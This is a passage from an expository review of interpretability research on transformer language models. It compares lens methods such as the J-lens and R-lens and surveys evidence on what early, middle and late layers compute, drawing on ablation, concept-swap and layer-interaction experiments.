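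This is weak evidence that the layers are empty, because the tuned lens also fails to use information that is certainly there. The current token helps predict the next one ("States" is far more likely than usual after "United"), but a lens whose advantage comes from ignoring the input does not use even this information.

In the early layers, the J-lens vectors lie in a small subspace, so they are nearly perpendicular to those of the other two lenses. Between 38% and 58% depth, their cosine similarity with the logit lens's vectors rises from near zero to about 0.7. The two lenses' top tokens still rarely match in this range, but the J-lens often shows concepts there that the logit lens does not. Disagreement between lenses therefore does not show that a layer is unreadable.

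### Errors that grow with distance

The J-lens averages the effects of small changes to an activation, then multiplies the result by the whole activation. This is exact only if the rest of the network behaves linearly. Let f(h) be the average final residual vector, at the current and later positions, as a function of the activation h at an earlier layer. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* divides the lens's error into two parts. The first is the error of the best linear map from h to f(h). The second is the gap between that map and the average Jacobian, which disappears if the activations are Gaussian.

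An example with a single coordinate shows the first kind of error. Suppose the activation h is Gaussian with mean 0, and the output is f(h) = h². The slope of f is 2h, which averages to zero, and the best linear map also has a slope of zero, so no linear lens can show that the activation completely determines the output.

For the second kind, suppose h is always close to -1 or +1, and f jumps from -1 to +1 halfway between them. The best-fit line through these points has a slope of about 1, but f is flat wherever activations occur, so its average slope is close to zero. A fitted linear map would therefore recover content that the J-lens would miss.

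In Qwen3-8B, both errors shrink toward the end of the network. The J-lens is therefore least accurate in the early layers, where its readouts are noisiest, as the second explanation requires. This shows that the average map summarizes the later layers poorly, but it doesn't show that the map makes the lens miss any particular concept.

However, the same paper found that individual Jacobians are larger for early layers than for late ones, so early changes do not have weak effects. The problem is more likely that these effects depend too much on the context for one matrix to describe them.

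### Mixing two countries

To look for a change at the onset without relying on the J-lens, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 ambiguous inputs. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two countries' embeddings:

(1 - α) e_B + α e_A

Here e_A and e_B are the embeddings of countries A and B, and α is the proportion of A. The researchers tested 16 pairs of single-token country names in each of 40 sentences, for 640 combinations. For each combination, they increased α from 0 to 1 and recorded the residual stream at the blended token.

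They then measured where each activation lay on the line between the two pure cases. If h_l(α) is the activation at layer l, its position is

share_l(α) = (h_l(α) - h_l(0)) · (h_l(1) - h_l(0)) / ||h_l(1) - h_l(0)||²

The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A at every layer, so only the path between them can differ.

In the early layers, the share rose smoothly and roughly in proportion to α. From about 38% depth, it stayed near 0 until α reached a threshold, then jumped to near 1. If the threshold is 0.5, for instance, a blend that is 40% country A has a share of about 0.4 in an early layer but close to 0 in a middle one. The jump remained similarly sharp through the rest of the network.

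This result cannot be an artifact of the J-lens, because the formula contains neither J_l nor the unembedding matrix. The formula compares activations only with others from the same sentence, layer and position. The result is therefore the best evidence that something in the model itself changes around the onset.

The change is more gradual than a boundary at 38% depth suggests. Gurnee and colleagues also measured the width of the response, which is how much α has to increase for the share to go from 10% to 90%. The width is 0.8 when the share rises in exact proportion to α. It fell steeply between about 21% and 42% depth, so the transition begins well before the onset that the lens measures indicate.

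This calculation separated the part of the activation along the two countries' lens vectors from what remained after removing the 16 strongest lens vectors. The transition was somewhat narrower in the first part and reached its minimum width earlier there. This comparison depends on the lens, but the steep fall occurred in both parts.

An average share of 0.5 could mean that every activation lies halfway between the two countries, or that half represent one country and half the other. The shares for individual sentences, measured at the most ambiguous blend for each pair, distinguish these cases. In the early layers, most shares were near 0.5. About halfway through the model, the shares for the part of the activation along the lens vectors had split into two groups, near 0 and near 1, while many shares for the remainder were still near 0.5. By the middle of the middle band, the shares for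 both parts had split.

The share could still hide an earlier decision, because the residual stream keeps the blended embedding unless a later layer cancels it. Suppose α is 0.4 and an early layer has already written an update that represents only country B. If the two pure embeddings differ by a length of 1, and the two pure updates differ by 0.25 in the same direction, the share is 0.4 / 1.25, or 0.32, which looks almost proportional. If later layers increase the 0.25 difference to 9, the share falls to 0.04. Some of the sharpening may therefore come from a growing signal rather than a new decision.

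A proportional response also doesn't mean that the early layers are empty, since the activations still distinguish the two countries. When the input was unambiguous, the J-lens ranked a country's name high after only a few layers, but for the most ambiguous blends it didn't do so until about 38% depth. However, the country is the input token itself, so the early readouts show that the lens can find the current word, but not that it can find anything the model has inferred from it.

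Gurnee and colleagues found another sign of the onset without using a lens, this time in the model's weights. They measured how unevenly the attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer, respond to the directions used by individual MLP neurons. A high score means some heads specialize in those directions. The score rose moderately above the random level at the onset and soon fell back to that level. This supports a change at that depth, but because the rise was brief, it is weak evidence for a boundary between two long bands.

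### Stable regions in other models

Models other than Claude also respond sharply to blended activations. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues blended the last-token activations of two prompts after the first layer. They then ran the remaining layers and measured how far the final residual vector moved from its value for the first prompt.

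Two prompts began "The house at the end of the street was", with one ending in "very" and the other in "in". As the blend moved from one prompt to the other in Qwen2-0.5B, the output hardly changed, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For another pair, ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost linearly. The researchers call the areas where the output hardly changes "stable regions" and suggest that similar prompts usually share one.

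They also tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts on models from the OLMo and Qwen2 families. The jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. Models with random weights responded almost linearly, so passing through many layers is not enough to produce the effect. They saw similar results in several other families, but not in Gemma.

Unlike the experiment on Sonnet 4.5, these experiments measure only the end of the network, so they cannot show where the switch occurs. However, when Janiak and colleagues blended activations after layer 7 of the 28-layer Qwen2-1.5B, the response was smoother than when they blended after layer 1 but still had a clear jump. Layers after the first quarter of that model must therefore produce at least some of the sharpness.

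Stable regions also give a concrete reason why the J-lens would fail in early layers. A Jacobian measures the slope at the activation, so in a flat region it understates how much the output would change if the activation moved to another region. This is the same problem as in the earlier step example, but in many dimensions. Replacing "very" with "in" changes the prediction completely, but moving the activation for "very" slightly toward the one for "in" may change it very little.

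### Word pieces, names and grammar

Researchers attribute the joining of word pieces, among other tasks, to early layers. A tokenizer may split "photosynthesis" into several tokens, beginning with "phot", none of which has the meaning of the whole word. Attention has to bring information about the earlier pieces to the last one, where an MLP can recognize the combination. Even if the early layers do this perfectly, the J-lens has no entry for the complete word. In one example from Sonnet 4.5, its closest match for this concept was "phot".

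*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, describes how models complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the token "Jordan", the model combines information about that token with information about the previous one, "Michael". The MLPs then use the combination to look up facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago". This happens before the text mentions sport, so abstract content can form at a name well before the model needs it.

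Early layers also process grammar. As Rahbar (2026) notes in *The Ignition Index*, Tenney and colleagues found in 2019 that different linguistic features peak at different depths in BERT, an earlier transformer. But some grammatical processing continues past the early layers. In the open models that Cheng and colleagues studied, classifiers that detect swapped words or misplaced clauses generally worked best between about 20% and 60% depth.

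The J-lens is poorly suited to showing grammatical and bookkeeping information at any depth. At 50% depth in Sonnet 4.5, the features that align least with lens vectors mostly concern syntax and bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation. Gurnee and colleagues also built a probe for verb tense, a direction in the residual stream that separates past-tense from present-tense text. Within the middle band, a past-tense sentence raised the probe's value by about six standard deviations, but "past" remained far down the J-lens readout. A layer can therefore contain a lot of grammatical information even if its readout looks like noise.

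### A lens for the early layers

If the J-lens's approximation is the problem, a better approximation should reveal concepts in earlier layers. Blank and colleagues (2026), in *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, changed how the lens traces effects backward through the network. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of fitted lenses, explains that this change leaves the model's own calculations unchanged. The two lenses can therefore be compared directly on the same activations.

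The R-lens uses three rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for dividing the credit for an output among the parts of the input:

- When a layer rescales a vector, the lens treats the scaling factor as a constant.
- For the activation function SiLU(z) = z σ(z), where σ(z) lies between 0 and 1, it treats σ(z) as a constant.
- When an MLP multiplies the outputs of two branches, it gives each branch half the credit instead of counting both in full.

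The second rule shows why this might help. At z = -2, σ(z) is 0.12, so SiLU outputs -0.24. The slope is -0.09, and multiplying it by z gives +0.18, which has the wrong sign. The R-lens uses σ(z) in place of the slope, which gives the correct output of -0.24.

The slope correctly describes the effect of a small change, but a lens has to translate the whole activation. Errors like the one above can accumulate over dozens of layers. The R-lens reduces these errors, but it no longer measures the true effect of a small change, which was the original justification for the J-lens.

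Blank and colleagues tested the R-lens on five kinds of prompts with a known hidden concept and counted how often the concept ranked in the top ten at each layer. The R-lens had no advantage over the J-lens in the smallest dense model or in the smallest mixture-of-experts model, a type that uses only some of its MLPs for each token. In every other model, the R-lens did better both in the first half of the layers and overall. Its lead grew with model size and was largest in the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The J-lens may also be less reliable in small models, since *J-lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a failed attempt to replicate it on GPT-2.

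Some of the individual differences are striking.

| Token | Concept | R-lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sushi" | Japan | Layer 2 | Layer 14 |
| "Jordan", after "Michael" | basketball | Layer 4 | Layer 20 |
| "aganst" (misspelled) | against | Layer 4 | Never at this token |
| "Verona" | Italy | First at about layer 5 | Rank above 1,000 |

Blank and colleagues conclude that early layers clearly contain some verbalizable content. The examples alone do not settle this. Sushi and Japan appear together so often in text that their embeddings may already be related, so a readout of "Japan" at layer 2 may not show that the model has looked up a fact. The "basketball" readout is more convincing if it depends on the first name. Comparing "Michael Jordan" with a sentence about visiting Jordan would test that.

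They also found causal evidence. On 30 two-step questions, they removed the hidden concept's direction from the activations at the second-to-last token, then sampled eight answers per question. When they intervened only in the first half of the layers, removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy much more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens direction in all models except the two smaller mixture-of-experts models.

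The directions the R-lens finds therefore seem to matter for the answer. But the first half of the layers can include the start of the middle band, so some of the damage may occur there. A stricter test would remove the directions only in the layers before the band starts, and compare the damage with the damage from removing an unrelated concept.

Blank and colleagues also trained linear probes to tell ten concepts apart, such as ten famous athletes. They used the first layer where the probes were nearly perfect as a rough guide to the earliest depth at which a lens could work. The R-lens found concepts closer to this depth than the J-lens did. It found landmarks even before this depth, so the guide is not a strict limit.

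Other researchers have had mixed results with the R-lens. Gong and colleagues used it to search for concepts made of several tokens in five open models. The R-lens ranked the target in the top ten on 54.5% of prompts, compared with 36.6% for the J-lens. But they searched only each model's middle band, so the R-lens may be better in general rather than specifically in early layers. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, found no improvement from the R-lens in the early layers on its own task.

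The choice of lens also affects the bands themselves. In Qwen3.6-27B, a CKA heatmap of the R-lens vectors had roughly two or three distinct bands, while the J-lens had four or five. The two lenses differed most in the early layers, which is a good reason not to treat the blocks in a J-lens heatmap as fixed parts of a model. The reviewer Anthropic invited reproduced the paper's core claims on the same Qwen model, but similarly suspected that some of the structural details may have other explanations or not generalize.

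### Depth is not the only thing that matters

Whether a layer contains a concept can also depend on the token. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, gave Qwen3.6-27B a passage and a table that paired languages with symbols, then asked for the symbol that matched the passage's language. The question did not name the language, so the model had to identify it.

Mazaheri replaced the activation at the position where the model answers with one from a prompt in another language, then used the readout three to five layers later to measure how much of the new language had carried over. The transfer was concentrated in the middle layers. Replacing the activation at layer 39 of 64 had about 25 to 38 times the largest effect found below those layers. Most of the content at layer 39 came from attention.

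A readable form of the language seems to first appear at the answer position at about 60% depth, rather than being present from the start but missed by the lens. Mazaheri cautions that a weak effect in earlier layers does not prove that the language is absent there, because the replacement could destroy an early representation or the lens could fail to read it.

This fits the R-lens examples, most of which come from tokens that themselves evoke the concept. At "sushi" or "Jordan", the model needs only the current token and perhaps its neighbors. At the end of a question, attention first has to bring in the relevant information from other positions. The kurtosis and autocorrelation curves combine many positions, so they cannot separate these cases.

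Very early activations also contain information about context. *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) compared each early activation with its own final activation and with those of 39 other texts ending in the same token. In all six models, activations at the first measured layer were on average closer to their own final activation than to the others. The last token alone cannot explain this difference, but the result does not show that the extra information is abstract or that the model could put it into words.

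"Noisy" therefore fairly describes early J-lens readouts but not the early layers themselves, which contain the current token, some information about its context and probably some facts about familiar words and names. Calling these layers empty is most defensible for concepts that attention has not yet brought to the position being read.

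## What do the middle layers do that the others do not?

The J-lens cannot read everything the early layers hold, so clearer readouts from the middle layers do not prove that those layers do a different kind of work. Interventions such as deleting a layer or removing part of what it holds are a better test, because the resulting errors show what later layers use it for.

The evidence supports a special role for some of the content in the middle layers. Removing a small part of the activations in the middle band of Claude Sonnet 4.5 makes it fail at questions with an unstated intermediate step. On ordinary text, a model can usually lose any one middle layer and still make mostly the same predictions. Both results can be true because most next-token predictions don't need such a step. The band is not uniform, and its edges depend on the measure.

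### Deleting and swapping whole layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, intervened on every layer of four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, which have 12 to 48 layers and up to 6.9 billion parameters. In one experiment they deleted a layer, so that the residual stream passed unchanged to the next one. In another they swapped two adjacent layers, for example by running layer 11 before layer 10. They then compared the altered model's predictions with the original model's on a large mixed collection of text.

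The models typically kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions after one layer was deleted or two neighboring layers were swapped. Middle layers tolerated both changes best, and swapping did less damage than deleting. Deleting the first layer, however, made every model spread its predictions over a very large number of tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, but not in GPT-2.

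Belrose and colleagues had also found that deleting any single layer except the first hardly increased the prediction error. Lad and colleagues suggest that the first layer is an extension of the embedding, because it moves the token into the coordinates all the other layers use. Deleting single layers therefore distinguishes the first layer from the rest more clearly than it distinguishes an early band from a middle one.

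The tolerance also has limits. A model that keeps 72% of its top predictions has still changed more than a quarter of them, and the damage grows quickly when several layers are removed at once. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, removed blocks of consecutive layers and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty. In the 32-layer Pythia-2.8B, removing layers 13 to 16 more than doubled perplexity, from 22 to 51, while removing layers 1 to 4 did far more damage, raising it to 1,782.

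Even this contrast does not hold in every model. In Amber-7B, an open model with the same number of layers, removing layers 1 and 2 raised perplexity from 11 to 27, while removing layers 27 and 28 raised it to 56.

### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues combined the deletion results with other measurements, some of them from the Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, and proposed four stages.

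| Stage | Proposed work | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins word pieces and names into units | Early attention goes mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Builds up meaning from context | Classifiers for word meaning improve toward the middle |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidate next tokens | Logit-lens readouts narrow from about the midpoint |
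| Residual sharpening | Suppresses unsuitable candidates | Neurons that lower token scores become common near the end |

For the second stage, the researchers trained linear classifiers to decide whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell, but it ranged only from about 52% to 63%. Guessing gives 50%, so the classifiers recovered little of the word's meaning at any depth.

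The four stages do not match the three bands in Sonnet 4.5 very well. The model's middle band is long enough to contain parts of both feature engineering and prediction ensembling, and the change that Lad and colleagues see near the midpoint would fall inside it. They also acknowledge that the stage boundaries are approximate, that one layer can contribute to several stages, and that individual tokens may follow different paths from the average.

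### Do the middle layers have the best features?

Another way to look for a distinct function is to use each layer's activations as input for other tasks. *Layer by Layer* (2025) did this with the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, which tests how well vectors for whole texts support tasks such as classification, search and judging similarity. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last layer, by an average of 2% to 16% depending on the model. The best layer was often near the middle.

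*Does Representation Matter?* (2024) found an advantage of at least 2% for the middle layers in three smaller tests, on Pythia 410M, LLM2Vec and Mamba 130M. Mamba has no attention, so the pattern is not limited to transformers.

But the last layer is a weak baseline. Its activations have to predict the next token, which may make them poorly suited to describing a text as a whole. When a middle layer does better than the last one, the reason may have more to do with the end of the network than with the middle. Information that first becomes accessible in the middle can also remain accessible in later layers. For example, the performance of Cheng and colleagues' sentiment classifiers reached a plateau during the peak in intrinsic dimension and stayed near it afterward.

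*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found a different curve on the same benchmark. Scores for classification, search and similarity rose from the early to the middle layers, dipped over an intermediate range of layers and recovered near the top. The best scores usually came from the last few layers, though often not from the very last. Information about the exact words of a text was hardest to recover in the intermediate range, but scores for meaning did not improve there.

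Middle layers are therefore a sensible place to look for abstract features, and usually a better one than the final layer. But feature quality alone does not identify a band with its own function, partly because information can be available in a layer without the model using it.

### Exchanging one concept for another

Gurnee and colleagues tested for use directly. They measured how much of an activation lies along the lens vectors for two concepts, such as "spider" and "ant", and exchanged the two amounts. If the columns of V are the two lens vectors and V^+ is the pseudoinverse of V, the amounts are c = V^+ h and the new activation is

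h' = h + V(c_swapped - c)

For example, if an activation has 5 of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the swap gives it 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant" and leaves everything outside these two directions unchanged. On the prompt about how many legs the animal that spins webs has, this swap changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from "8" to "6".

The researchers repeated the test on 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the hidden concept. The answer changed to match the replacement in 70% of cases in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The answer could also change without an intermediate step if the "spider" vector partly encoded "eight". But swapping the hidden concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the depth, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has worked out the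 answer.

The model can also use a single lens vector to answer several kinds of question. Replacing the vector for "France" with the one for "China" changed the answers to questions about the capital, the language and the continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. At normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps worked for countries and none of 48 worked for numbers. The model may use a different mechanism for small numbers, or it may represent them in directions that differ from the lens vectors of the number words.

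### Content shared between languages

If the middle layers represent concepts rather than words, some of their content should not depend on the language of the text. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which multilingual features were most concentrated in the middle layers, especially in larger models.

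In a causal experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of "small". The English words "big" and "bigger" appeared in the middle layers alongside the Chinese answer. When the researchers swapped the two English words for "long" and "longer", the model's answer changed from the Chinese for "big" to the Chinese for "long".

The swap is better evidence than the readout alone, because He and colleagues found that the language of a readout depends on the text used to fit the lens. It is only one example, but it shows that later layers can turn a change along English-word directions into a different Chinese word. It does not show that the model translates from English, because the lens vectors for "big" in the two languages may overlap, in which case the swap also alters the Chinese answer directly.

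In a larger experiment, the same researchers gave the model eight passages and replaced the name of each passage's language with another across the tokens of the question that followed. When they replaced Spanish with French and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The information that keeps the model writing in Spanish is therefore at least partly separate from the concept "Spanish" that it uses to answer questions.

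"Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in both cases. A concept can be readable in the middle layers even when the model does not use it for the current task, so readouts alone cannot establish what those layers do.

### A small part of the activation with large effects

The swaps act on a small part of each activation. To estimate how many lens vectors are active at once, Gurnee and colleagues approximated each activation with more and more of them, until adding another improved the approximation no more than adding a random direction. They found almost none in the first third of the layers and about 25 at a typical position in the middle band. Together, these vectors explain at most 10% of the variance beyond chance.

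Related words tend to be active together, so 25 vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were in the readout's top 25 anywhere in the band, and only one or two at a single layer. When the list was 80 words from one category, such as animals, nearly all of them appeared by the time the model had read the first few, including many it had not yet reached.

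This content matters more than its small share of the variance suggests. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers built a vector for each hidden concept by averaging activations, without using the lens. They then split each vector into a part that 25 lens vectors could express, which held about 10% to 15% of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping only the first part changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of cases, and in 6% when the researchers also held the concept's lens-vector amounts at their original values.

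We would expect the lens vectors to have some advantage, because the method selects directions for their average effect on the output. But this does not explain why changing "spider" to "ant" produces "6" rather than "ant".

The model also uses information in the remaining variance. When it continued a passage with lines of equal width, it broke them at roughly the right column, although no character counts appeared in the readouts. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not change the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the width of a line, numbers appeared in the readouts and the same swap changed the answer. The model must therefore track line width in a form that the lens does not show. A description of the middle band based on lens readouts leaves out most of what its layers hold, including information the model uses.

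### How the weights treat lens vectors

If later layers make special use of lens vectors, the model's weights should respond to them more strongly than to other directions. For a direction v of length 1 at layer l, Gurnee and colleagues define the gain of the next MLP as

gain(v) = ||MLP_(l+1)(v)|| / median ||MLP_(l+1)(u)||

where u stands for random directions of the same length. A gain of 1 means that the MLP responds no more strongly to v than to a typical random direction.

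The gain of the J-lens vectors was about 1 before the middle band, rose to about 10 within it, and fell again in the last layers. For comparison, the researchers measured the gain of the directions in which individual neurons of the preceding MLP write, and it stayed near 1 throughout.

The measure is artificial because it feeds the MLP one isolated direction, while a real activation combines many. Some of the gain may also come from how the lens is defined, since J_l includes the effect of the next MLP and so favors directions the MLP responds to. But this is also true in the early layers, where the gain was about 1, so the rise at the start of the band is more informative than the value of 10 itself.

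### Which tasks suffer when the content is removed?

The broadest test of function removed this content during many different tasks. At every token position, Gurnee and colleagues removed the activation's components along the ten most active lens vectors. They spared the vectors for the model's ten most likely output tokens, to avoid simply blocking the answer. Light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation covered different ranges of layers.

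| Little affected, even by heavy ablation | Clearly impaired |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Two-step reasoning |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Open factual questions (TriviaQA) |
| Sentiment classification | Summarization and translation |
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable | Completing analogies |
| Finding the odd one out | Decoding a cipher and writing sonnets |

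Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions from almost perfect to nearly zero. On the other impaired tasks, Sonnet 4.5 performed well below an intact Haiku 4.5. Predictions on ordinary text changed much less. Performance on math problems fell less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because writing the steps down meant it had to keep less in its activations.

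Gurnee and colleagues conclude that this content is necessary for flexible reasoning but not for more automatic processing. The two-step questions support this well. But the other tasks also differ in the kind of answer they require. The model chooses or copies an answer in nearly all the spared tasks, while it produces text in most of the impaired ones. Small errors also accumulate in long outputs. If an ablation had an independent 2% chance of spoiling each word, a one-word answer would be unaffected 98% of the time, but a 100-word summary only 13% of the time.

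Answer length cannot explain everything, because TriviaQA answers are short. MMLU and TriviaQA both depend heavily on factual knowledge, yet only TriviaQA suffered. Recognizing an answer among several options may need less of this content than recalling the answer does. Giving the model the same questions with and without answer options would separate the effect of the format from that of the reasoning.

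### The middle band is not uniform

A concept can have different roles at different depths within the band. Gurnee and colleagues wrote prompts that imply a concept without naming it, such as a description of a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model either to name the country or to name a country the sentence did not describe. They kept 63 items on which the model did both reliably, and removed the lens vector for the implied concept ("France" in this example) from one of two ranges of layers.

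| Layers with the concept removed | Asked to name it | Asked to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| 38–54 | Almost unchanged | Says it about five times as often |
| 75–92 | Says it less often | Says it even less often than before |

Removing a different concept from the same category, with a change of equal size, made the model fail to avoid the implied concept only slightly more often. General damage therefore probably does not explain the effect at layers 38 to 54. The model seems to need an early representation of "France" to check what it must not say, but it can still name France without one, perhaps by inferring it again from the other clues.

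The later layers are closer to the output, so removing "France" there makes the model less likely to produce the word, whatever the instruction. Because the late ablation suppresses the forbidden word directly, it cannot test whether the model still represents what to avoid.

Connections within the model also vary across the band. Gurnee and colleagues compared the weights of MLP neurons with features that align strongly or weakly with a few lens vectors. The neurons' input weights favored the strongly aligned features most in the first part of the band, and their output weights favored them most toward its end. The attention heads that best carry lens vectors from one token to another are concentrated in the first half. When the researchers inserted a concept into the model's activations, the model reported it 54% of the time. Disabling the top 1% of these attention heads reduced that rate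 to 9% but changed only 5% of next-token predictions on ordinary text. Disabling random heads from the same layers changed 2% of those predictions.

Readouts throughout the middle band of Sonnet 4.5 contain persistent, abstract content, but how later layers use that content changes across the band.

### Could the layers simply refine a guess?

A simpler account needs no bands. Training pushes every layer's update toward a better final prediction, so each layer may make a small correction to a running guess, much as its neighbors do. On this view, representations change steadily with depth, and "early", "middle" and "late" are just convenient labels. Belrose and colleagues connect their deletion results to a 2016 study by Veit and colleagues, which found that image networks with the same additive design also keep working when individual layers are removed.

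A little algebra shows why this account predicts that neighbors are interchangeable. Suppose layer i runs just before layer j, and their updates are F_i and F_j. Let

D_ij = F_j(h + F_i(h)) - F_j(h)

D_ij is how much the update of layer j changes because layer i ran first. In the normal order, the two layers together add F_i(h) + F_j(h) + D_ij. Deleting layer i removes F_i(h) + D_ij, while swapping the layers changes the result by only D_ij - D_ji. If each layer makes a small correction that hardly depends on its neighbor, both D terms are close to zero. Swapping then has almost no effect, and deleting a layer removes only its own small contribution.

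This fits much of what Lad and colleagues found. Middle layers tolerated both deletion and swapping, and swapping did less damage. Swapping two layers should have been much more harmful if every layer needed the finished output of the one before it.

Gradual refinement explains hidden steps less well. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. In the readouts, 21 reached first place at a relative depth of about 71%, 42 followed about eight percentage points deeper, and 49 came first only in the final layers. Replacing activations at different depths confirmed this order. 21 is a step towards 49 rather than a rough version of it, because the model has to compute 21 before doubling it. The model's sharp commitment to one of two blended countries near the start of the band is also hard to explain as gradual change.

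Both accounts could be partly right. Ordinary text may need mostly small corrections, while a minority of prompts require steps in a fixed order. Average accuracy after deleting a layer would then barely reflect the effect on those prompts. A better test would be to delete or swap middle layers while the model answers two-step questions, and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop on one-step questions of equal difficulty.

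### A synergistic core in the middle layers

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues argue along similar lines that the middle layers look dispensable only on tasks that don't need to combine information. Their evidence comes from partial information decomposition, which divides what two sources reveal about a target:

total = redundant + unique to source 1 + unique to source 2 + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either source alone, while synergistic information requires both. Suppose the sources are two fair coin tosses and the target is whether they match. Either toss alone gives no information about the target, but the two together determine it, so the one bit of information is entirely synergistic. If both sources are instead copies of the same toss and the target is its result, the bit is entirely redundant.

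One study recorded the length of each attention head's output vector over 100 generated tokens, calculated how pairs of heads jointly predicted their own next values, and ranked the heads from most redundant to most synergistic. In Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, the middle layers ranked as most synergistic, and the early and late layers as most redundant. DeepSeek V2 Lite showed the same pattern when the units were experts, the alternative MLPs in a mixture-of-experts model. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually.

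This method is a useful check on the three-band picture because it uses neither a lens nor the vocabulary. However, it measures only the length of a head's output vector and not its direction, so it ignores most of what the head writes. It also leaves out the MLPs of ordinary transformers. The scores are ranks rescaled within each model, so they show that middle layers are relatively more synergistic, but not by how much.

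The interventions are more persuasive. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads reduced accuracy on a set of math problems more than adding it to random heads, and adding it to the redundant heads reduced accuracy the least. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, training the synergistic half of the heads with reinforcement learning improved math performance more than training the redundant half or a random half, with five runs per condition. Ordinary supervised training showed no such difference, which the researchers attribute to its tendency to encourage memorization.

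Disturbing redundant heads has little effect, while deleting early layers does great damage. This may be because deletion also removes a layer's MLP, and redundant heads can by definition stand in for one another. The comparison between synergistic and redundant heads does not establish that synergy itself, rather than layer position, explains the difference, because synergistic heads are also more often in the middle layers. Comparing the two types within the same layer would separate these explanations.

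### Computation that layers produce only together

Kim and Lim measured the interaction D_ij, the quantity on which the gradual account depends. If layer j writes "eight" only when layer i has already written "spider", its whole update is interaction. If layer j writes the same thing whether or not layer i has written "spider", the interaction is zero.

They extended the idea to groups of up to six neighboring layers. For three layers, they took the result of running all three, subtracted the results of running each pair, added back the results of running each layer alone, and subtracted the original input. The remainder is the effect that needs all three layers. A layer would produce such an effect if it wrote "eight" only after one layer had supplied "spider" and another "legs", but not if it responded to each separately.

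The researchers divided the size of this effect by the size of the last layer's update and averaged over groups of neighboring layers in seven Pythia, OLMo and Amber models. For pairs, the ratio rose during training from 0.30–0.43 to 0.52–0.80. For groups of six, it rose from 0.02–0.07 to 0.37–1.40. The ratio can exceed 1 because the separate effects may partly cancel. Pairs interact somewhat even with little or no training, because any change in a layer's input alters its output. The much larger increase for groups of six is harder to explain this way.

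In all 35 comparisons, removing the joint effect also did more damage than removing a random vector of the same size. For groups of three in Pythia-6.9B, the removal multiplied perplexity by 809 on average, compared with 2 for the random vector. In Amber-7B, the factors were only 1.8 and 1.05. The comparison is lenient because most random directions have little effect on a model. Even so, layers that made nearly independent corrections should not produce joint effects this large.

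These results count against the purest version of gradual refinement, but they do not show stronger interaction in the middle band. In six of the seven models, the four-layer group with the strongest interaction was in roughly the first third of the network, and in Amber-7B it was near the end. Layers 13 to 16 of Pythia-2.8B, close to the middle, had the weakest interaction of any group of four. In all seven models, pairs of layers with similar activations according to CKA tended to interact less. A long CKA block may therefore mark a stretch where neighboring layers work fairly independently, as gradual refinement predicts.

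The synergistic core and these interactions thus appear at different depths, but the methods used to find them measure different things. The core is found by tracking how the size of head outputs changes from token to token, and the interactions by removing layers and recalculating their neighbors' updates. Fu and colleagues used a third measure, the part of a layer's effect that a linear map cannot reproduce, and found it strongest in the middle layers of three small models.

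Kim and Lim's measurements also cover only adjacent layers on Wikipedia text. They could miss the dependencies that matter most for hidden steps, because a model may work out a concept in one layer and not use it until many layers later. Measuring interactions between distant layers on two-step questions would show whether these dependencies are concentrated in the middle band.

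## When do the layers turn to the next token?

The middle layers can represent a concept that the model is not about to say, but the last layer has to predict the next token. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, J-lens readouts switch to that token only in the last few layers. The model may work out its prediction earlier, since in open models a trained lens can recover many predictions long before they can be decoded with the unembedding matrix. Much of the late layers' work therefore seems to be converting a prediction into a form that can be decoded with that matrix and adjusting its probability.

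### Next-token accuracy

Next-token accuracy is the share of positions at which a readout's top k tokens include the model's top prediction. If a readout's top three tokens are "zoo", "animals" and "seals", in that order, and the model's top prediction is "seals", the position counts for k = 3 but not for k = 1. The metric compares the readout with the model's prediction, not with the actual next token in the text, so a lens can score 100% on a model that is often wrong.

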